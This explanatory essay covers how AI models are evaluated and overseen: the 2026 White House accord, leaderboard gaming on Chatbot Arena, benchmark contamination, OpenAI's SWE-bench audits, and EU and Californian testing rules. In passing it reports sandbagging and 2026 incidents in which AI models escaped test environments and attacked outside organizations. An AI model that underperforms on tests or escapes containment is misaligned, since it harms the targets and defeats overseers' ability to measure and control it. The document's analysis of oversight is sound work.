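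On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The accord is one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

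The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will carry out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

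None of the four layers includes publishing the results. In 2023 companies promised to publish a report on each significant model. In the Accord they accepted more outside checking, but the findings go to each company's own board. The board can act on them, but customers and researchers will learn only what the company chooses to share.

The phrase "operating as intended" also limits what the auditor must check. If a company intends its filter to block 90% of dangerous requests and the filter does, it is operating as intended, whether or not 90% is enough. The value of the audit therefore depends heavily on the standards behind it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories named no common auditor or single testing method, and will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

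People who audit technology companies soon objected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market for audits also protects those who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Both work for firms that stand to gain from rules that keep out cheap competitors, but they have identified a real weakness, since a company that hires its own auditor has the same reason to choose a lenient one as to choose an easy test.

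The original text had no firm deadlines and left the consequences of a breach unclear, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The administration addressed the first problem on December 3, when officials met the companies and the White House published a set of dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the main ones. By December 31, 2026, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By January 31, 2027, the companies must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They also made a looser promise that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

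The companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by December 31, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. The roadmap will be public, but it need not include any test results.

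The order of the Accord's dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are internal, so they may differ between companies. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

### The case for pledges

The most obvious advantage of voluntary pledges is speed. The White House obtained its first commitments about four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. The Accord will put an outside auditor in six large companies within about three months of signing, if they keep to its dates.

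Pledges can also spread a practice across an industry. The number of published safety frameworks grew from three to twelve after the Seoul summit. Some companies might have written one anyway, but the summit gave them a common deadline and made it easy to see who had missed it.

Early rules for a new technology are likely to be wrong in places, and a pledge leaves companies free to try different methods. This freedom may partly explain the low scores for safety frameworks. Anthropic's 34% falls short of the peer ceiling of 54% because other companies had better ideas on some points. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for the others to call it impractical.

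Some promises have since become law. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Working examples made these rules easier for legislators to write. The Accord's signatories accepted that their own promises might also become law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

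Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation in California. A framework full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" would be hard to violate.

### The case against pledges

A broken pledge carries no formal penalty. When Google published a model card late, it received bad press and a letter from members of parliament, but it did not concede that it had broken a promise. Bad press matters least to companies whose customers care little about safety results, and those companies may most need outside pressure.

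Companies can also change their promises when these become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions to safety frameworks made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company may have good reason to drop a rule that proved useless, but outsiders often can't tell whether a change was justified, because companies don't always publish a log of changes with their reasons. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the present frameworks are better suited to helping a company manage its own risks than to helping outsiders hold it to account.

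Competition also discourages longer testing, because a company that delays a release bears the whole cost of the delay while its rivals can use the time to win its customers. Several developers allow for this in their frameworks by measuring risk relative to their competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, for instance, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

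Such a clause is reasonable for one company, since holding back does little good if the same danger already exists elsewhere. It becomes a problem when many companies adopt it. If each of five developers may relax its tests once a competitor has done so, one careless release can allow the other four to do the same.

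## Public leaderboards and the reward for high scores

Developers have reason to publish good capability scores even without a pledge or law, because a place near the top of a public leaderboard brings press coverage, customers and investors. Academics launched the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. It ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes its influence on the media, the AI industry and academia as enormous.

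Voters on Chatbot Arena simply choose the answer they like better, so a developer can climb the leaderboard without making its model any safer.

### How votes become ranks

A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that met weak opponents would look better than it is. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sports, which gives each AI model a strength β. The chance that model i beats model j is

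1 / (1 + exp(β_j − β_i)).

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into ratings like those in chess. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%. Two models can receive ratings without a direct contest, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

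Each rating has a margin of error because it is based on a limited number of votes. A model's official rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better than it, so models with overlapping margins can share a rank.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters a model whose true rating is 1200, and chance makes the measured rating either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. One entry scores 1200 on average. If the developer enters two copies under different names and publishes only the better score, it gets 1210 unless both copies come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score rises to 1205, although the model is no better. With ten copies, the developer gets 1210 almost every time.

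Real errors are sometimes larger than 10 points, so the best score keeps rising as the developer adds entries. The table shows the average gain from entering identical copies if the errors follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues got a margin of about ±20 points for their own small models. The narrower margin is typical of the sample ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's ranking software.

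| Private entries | Average gain, margin about ±20 | Average gain, margin about ±6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 5.1 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points | 7.4 points |

In practice, developers test variants that differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the top scorer is real. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. The best measured score will be about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that gap is luck, and the other half is there because the top scorer tends to be one of the better variants.

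### What the audit of Chatbot Arena found

Singh and colleagues studied 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The public data left out private entries, so from January to March 2025 they also collected 5,864 contests from the site and asked each model who had trained it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found no private entries from academic laboratories.

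These counts rely on the models' descriptions of themselves and cover three months that included a major Meta launch. They show that Meta tested many variants, but not that it always tests more than its rivals.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it less impressive than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" instead of the one it gave to users.

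To measure the advantage of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that submits many variants and keeps the best. The paper reports inconsistent results. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The lower figure is probably a revision, because the main text describes a simulation of actual contests, which the site's operator had criticized an earlier version for lacking.

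They also ran an experiment on the site itself, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unsurprising given margins of error of about ±20, but it shows that chance alone can place a model above several competitors in the list of scores. The official rank would not necessarily change, because it accounts for those margins.

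Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their suspicions began when Chatbot Arena seemed to show one of their models to users less often than competing models.

### The operator's reply and its later rules

Arena, as the operator is now called, replied that private testing has a minimal effect. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new users vote. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation confused finding a better variant, which Arena considers part of a benchmark's job, with picking one that scored well by luck.

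The distinction is correct, and the estimate of 11 points is plausible. It corresponds to a margin of just under ±10 points, which falls between the two columns of the table above. But 11 points can matter when the leading models are close together. Fresh votes also remove only the part of a lead that came from luck. A variant that is better at pleasing these voters keeps its lead, even if it is no better at anything else. The Decoder reports that the operator called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people.

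The two sides also disagreed about whether the site had favored large companies. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also promised to say explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the earlier text was unclear about this.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal in its policy of April 30, 2026. Providers may still test several variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

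The policy does address some of the other complaints. If a developer tested a model privately before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A provider that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and loses its place if it does not. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the site listed only 47 as retired.

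These rules protect readers from lucky scores and swapped models. But readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried, which a careful buyer would need to know to interpret the best variant's score.

### When test questions enter the training data

A developer can also get a misleading score without hiding anything or intending to cheat. Companies train models on vast amounts of text from the internet. Once researchers publish a benchmark, its questions and answers spread to other websites and end up in the training data for later models, which is called contamination. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out.

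In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal test from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems published before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Chance can hardly explain a difference that large. The more obvious explanation is that GPT-4 had memorized the older problems, though the newer ones may have been somewhat harder.

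Developers can also train for a kind of test without having seen the questions. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions from the site, the versions beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

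Arena objected that Arena-Hard has fixed questions and an AI judge, unlike the live site. These differences make the experiment weaker evidence about actual ranks. However, 7.3% of the live site's December 2024 questions in the researchers' data appeared again word for word the next month. Companies with more models on the site see more of its questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

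### Open tests and private tests

Keeping questions secret makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is an account of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

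They compare five tests, one of which is for people:

| Test | What is secret | What outsiders can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission test | Current questions | Specifications, and studies of how scores predict college grades | Some leakage, though people remember few questions |
| US government face recognition test | Test images | Protocols and detailed reports on each vendor | Limited view of the exact tasks |
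| SEAL, run by the company Scale AI | Questions and thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Upcoming questions, which users write | Ranking software and part of the data | Developers can publish selectively |
| HELM, run by Stanford University | Almost nothing | Questions, answers and scoring | Contamination |

The face recognition test comes closest to what they recommend. The government agency that runs it has no product to sell, and it publishes errors and demographic differences as well as rankings. SEAL has similar secrecy but is less independent, because Scale AI sells data to customers whose models it tests. It could unintentionally favor those customers if the data resembles the test tasks.

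AI tests also leak in a way the SAT does not. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions to those computers, where the developer can store them. A private test therefore needs new questions regularly, or an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions.

If only the design of a coding test is published, readers can judge whether it measures the right skill, but they can't find mistakes in the answer key. Someone with access to the questions still has to check them.

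### How secret tests could change what developers work on

A developer that knows which tasks are on a test has reason to work on those tasks and neglect others. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether an evaluator could prevent this without knowing every task that matters.

Suppose society needs a model to be equally good at coding, arithmetic and Swahili, but the evaluator can test only coding and arithmetic. If the evaluator publishes that list, the developer will ignore Swahili. If it instead keeps the list secret and announces that it will test one task chosen at random, a developer who thinks all three are equally likely will work on all three, even though the evaluator cannot test Swahili.

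In the formal version, the evaluator and the developer each know some of the possible tasks, and neither may know all of them. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete, no fixed and published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society. With one secret task drawn at random, the loss to society is at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

Here B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. The weights μ are how much each task matters to society, and π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if μ and π match and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The loss is therefore zero if the developer's expectations match society's priorities.

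The guarantee is weak if the developer's expectations are even moderately wrong. The loss cannot exceed B, so the formula gives no useful bound once the distance reaches 0.25. A developer that correctly guesses that Swahili will not appear is at a distance of 0.33.

Repeating the test makes it less secret, because developers learn from the tasks they see. If there are 400 possible tasks and the developer starts with the right expectations, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to 80% of B after the developer has seen 100 tasks, and disappears after about 133. Reaching that point takes about 133 rounds if the evaluator reveals one task per round, or 14 if it reveals ten. These are worst cases, and the real loss could be much smaller.

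Revealing fewer tasks makes each score noisier. If a model's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points on a one-task test and 5 points on a 16-task test. With more noise, developers also gain more from entering many variants and publishing the best, so a random test would need a strict limit on entries.

Truong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator keep looking for gaps, for example through reports of failures in real use, and add the missing tasks. The faster it does this, the more it can safely reveal. Their formula for the best number of tasks gives a surprisingly small number. With 400 possible tasks, scores from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an evaluator that corrects 10% of its task mix each round, the best number is between three and four, rising to about five if the evaluator corrects 20%. But the formula weights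 noise and lost coverage equally, and an evaluator that mainly wants a stable ranking would choose far more tasks.

A simulation compared random testing with published tests, using the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. It reduced the questions to eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator knew. Under random testing, developers came close to the best result for society if they knew about most of the skills and had enough tasks to practice on. They did not come close under published tests, however many tasks the evaluator used. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tasks, but peaked and then fell if it did.

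The simulation involved no real developers, so it shows how the theory behaves, not how companies would respond. The theory requires an evaluator that acts in society's interest and a developer that cares about the score, knows more than the evaluator, and overestimates what the evaluator can test. The last condition may be hard to maintain for dangerous capabilities because few organizations can test for them, and developers know most of those organizations. Truong and colleagues admit that private tests make it harder to hold the evaluator to account.

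### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Developers sometimes publish evidence against a test on which their own models score well. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped prepare in 2024, is a public set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model has to fix a bug in the code, and automated checks determine whether the fix works. Developers featured their scores in launch announcements, but they ran the test in different ways. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks. Anthropic averaged one model's score over 25 attempts and a later model's over five.

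On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Of the 138 often-failed tasks it examined, at least 59.4% had checks that reject correct solutions. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that some of the benchmark's tasks were in leading models' training data. This can compound the first problem, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the details that a faulty check requires.

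OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and published the faults it found, which was more awkward because it had recommended the benchmark only months earlier.

OpenAI stood to gain from this candor. It needs reliable tests to improve its own coding products, and a company that shows why an old benchmark is broken has more say in what replaces it. It also lost little, because the faults discredited its rivals' scores as much as its own, and a benchmark on which the best models score alike has little value in advertising. OpenAI would have less incentive to criticize a test on which it had a clear lead, or a safety test whose faults made its models look safe.

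Because OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, it was also more likely to find checks that were too strict than checks that were too lenient, which would mostly be among the tasks that models passed. The 59.4% therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark, and the audit gives little evidence of how many passes were undeserved.

OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to publish the audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), but only in September, more than six months later. Because the tasks are public, anyone who doubts OpenAI's claim about the checks can test it by running a correct repair against them. Outsiders have a much harder time confirming what a rival's model saw in training.

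## The European Union: compulsory evaluation, reported to the regulator

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models have been legally required to evaluate them since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so since August 2, 2026. By contrast, a company that breaks the White House Accord risks little more than embarrassment. Developers in the EU send their detailed results to the Commission's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public learns much less than the regulator.

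### The duty and the Code

The duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also attack them to look for weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm, for instance to public health or safety. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

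Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what to report. The Commission published a Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, to fill this gap, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that don't. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, describes a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code is obeying the law. However, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but grants the presumption only for following European harmonised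 standards, the formal technical standards meant to replace the Code.

### One model, from the first test to the report

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory that begins training a model above the threshold and notifies the Commission must confirm its safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

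The framework must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose this developer's next tier for hacking begins when a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in half of its attempts. The developer chose that figure itself, but CSET notes that setting the criteria in advance keeps a developer from adjusting its risk tolerance to suit a release. The voluntary frameworks of 2025, by contrast, did little to define how much risk the company would accept.

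During training, the developer runs quick automated tests at points it has set in advance, such as each doubling of the computing power used. Before release it makes a full assessment, which must cover four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It also looks for other systemic risks, describes how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

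Suppose the model completes the simulated attack in 4 of 10 attempts without safeguards, and in 1 of 10 with them. Both results are below the tier, but the developer must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's ability or attackers get around the safeguards. If the developer still judges the risk acceptable, it can release the model without the AI Office's approval.

A developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The office may allow 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release. The interim report need not include the full test results, so the office may wait three weeks for them, about as long as the public waited for Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

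| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What a public summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with the scoring, the testing effort and any human comparison scores | A high-level description |
| Raw evidence | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Every safeguard, with its limitations | A high-level description |
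| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and the access and resources they had | Nothing |
| Decision to release | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Nothing |
| Future plans | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months | Nothing |

In the example, the AI Office learns both success rates and can read at least five of the attempts. The attempts may show that the model failed because of a software fault, or because it refused a task that an attacker could have persuaded it to do. The public may learn only that the model is good at hacking and that the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

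Because the report must include all relevant results, a developer that runs a test five times may not report only the most reassuring run. It could still hide the others, but the Code also requires it to keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release and to hand this over on request.

The developer must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace it. The developer must update it sooner if something, such as a serious incident, undermines its reasons for releasing the model.

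### How little must become public

The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the developer is the first to judge what is necessary. The developer may also remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for publication. CSET criticized these limits for greatly reducing outside scrutiny of developers' practices.

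Several signatories publish more than this minimum. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain test scores as well as general descriptions of risks and safeguards. A developer could publish a much shorter card and still comply with the Code, whereas California and New York require public reports.

Confidential reporting lets a developer describe dangerous tests and new methods in full, but it leaves most of the checking to the AI Office. When METR's estimate cast doubt on Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, readers could compare the two because both were public. If developers published only summaries, the AI Office might be the only body able to make such a comparison.

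That requires enough staff to read the reports closely. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 people at the office worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. They wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

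### What counts as a rigorous test

The Code also sets a standard for the quality of tests, because a duty to test achieves little if the cheapest test satisfies it. A test must have internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate in the test setting. Developers can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against test questions entering the training data. A test must also have external validity, meaning that its result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Other people must also be able to reproduce the result.

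The imagined hacking test would probably not meet this standard. Four successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%, so the model may already have reached the 50% tier. Forty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to about 31% to 50%.

Developers must also work at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as they expect attackers to. AISI's experiments with token limits show how much this effort matters, and a developer that expects well-funded attackers could hardly justify a low limit. The Code requires precautions against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

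Test teams need suitable expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Terms such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the developer some discretion. Even so, CSET judged in 2025 that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing.

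### When outsiders must test

A developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, although the Code has no specific rule on who pays them. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission.

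A developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must explain the failed search in the Model Report and allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exemption makes sense while few organizations can test for some dangers. But a developer could offer terms that good evaluators refuse, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether the search was genuine.

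The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, usually one that has already had the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and small gains that add no material risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause harm in a materially different way or that it poses a materially greater risk.

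If a developer has fully assessed its best model and then releases a smaller, cheaper version that qualifies for every risk, it can skip the outside evaluation, the public summary and the six-monthly updates for that version. This rewards developers for assessing their best model thoroughly, because they can reuse the result.

A developer could also gain the exemption through a poor comparison. If both models score 95% on a saturated benchmark, one may still be much more capable than the other. To guard against this, the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error. Models on the market before the Code appeared can also serve as references without a full assessment. This exception matters less each year, because few new flagship models will be as weak as those of early 2025.

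Outside testing continues after release. Unless the same exemption applies, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The published findings give the public a source of information besides the developer's summary.

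### Whether the law freezes immature methods

A law that compels testing while the methods are still weak could lock those methods in. Developers would keep running the approved test after it stopped being informative, and would have little reason to pay for a better one. For example, a law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would have been out of date within two years, when OpenAI's audit exposed the benchmark's faults.

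The Code avoids this problem by not naming a benchmark. It requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what developers themselves accept, so a weak test could count as best practice if every developer used it. Under the higher standard, all developers may have to improve their methods when a university or government institute develops a better one. After a major advance in methods, a developer may also have to update the Model Report for a model it has already released.

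A standard that changes as research advances is harder to enforce, because the AI Office and a developer may disagree about which tests are the most advanced. To fine a developer for a poor test, the office may have to prove that a better one was available and suited the model.

The standard could also discourage developers from inventing better tests. Suppose a company finds a more accurate biology test that costs €2 million more per model. Once the test becomes the state of the art, the company may have to use it on every major release. Its rivals would face the same cost, but the company could have avoided the expense by not looking for the test. Universities, government institutes and independent evaluators don't have this disincentive, so progress may depend heavily on them.

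The Code also does little about the shortage of money for methods that everyone can use. It mentions the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods only in its introductory principles, and no commitment requires developers to publish a method. The AI Office can partly make up for this. It chairs a task force of signatories and sees how each developer tests its models, so its guidance could spread good ideas without revealing trade secrets. It has also begun to pay for technical work. The European Commission has invited bids for a contract that includes evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own.

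The objection has more force against the parts of the system that contain fixed numbers. The computing threshold, for example, may soon cover many models that are no longer among the most advanced. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates. A harmonised standard could bring a greater risk of freezing evaluation methods. If it prescribes particular tests, a developer could gain the presumption of conformity by running them even after researchers have found better ones.

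### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably don't train models above the threshold, so fewer companies follow the safety chapter than signed the Code. xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

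Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but has more freedom in how it does so. CSET suggests that the Commission may still use the Code to judge how much rigor to expect from developers that comply in other ways.

### What the Commission can do

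The AI Office relied on informal talks with developers for the first year, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls such talks the "first tool of choice". The Office can now also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

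For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If a rigorous test costs €10 million more than a weak one, the risk of a fine alone makes it worthwhile when the weak test carries more than a 1 in 60 chance of the maximum penalty. A first offense would probably bring a smaller fine, so the chance of punishment would have to be higher.

That chance depends on whether the AI Office can recognize a weak test. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office's evaluators can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. They can also make the developer stop logging their work, which makes it harder for the developer to collect private test questions. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with developers during at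 least the previous 12 months.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26.

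Mondaq describes two sets of questions, one sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and another about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, citing a report by Euractiv, adds that the AI Office asked what access developers had given to outside evaluators. The answers could show whether developers are using the exemptions properly. The Commission did not name the companies it had questioned.

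The requests followed several accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests in which it had internet access by mistake. On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

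In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

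Any case may depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

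Under that interpretation, a developer could be fined for failing to contain a dangerous test. This would encourage developers to secure their tests, but might also lead some to run fewer tests of hacking ability. Article 55 limits how far they could cut back, because it requires them to evaluate any model above the threshold that they release in the EU.

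## California and New York: compulsory public reports

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their findings, but it lets them choose the tests. New York will apply almost the same rule from January 1, 2027. The EU takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring developers to meet a standard for testing and send most of their results to a regulator.

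### What SB 53 requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. A company that trains such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

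Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer must report simple facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. It may put all of this in a system card.

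For a model above the threshold, the deadline rules out a delay like the three weeks Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could still argue that an experimental release is mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment, but that argument would be hard to defend for a model open to every user of an app.

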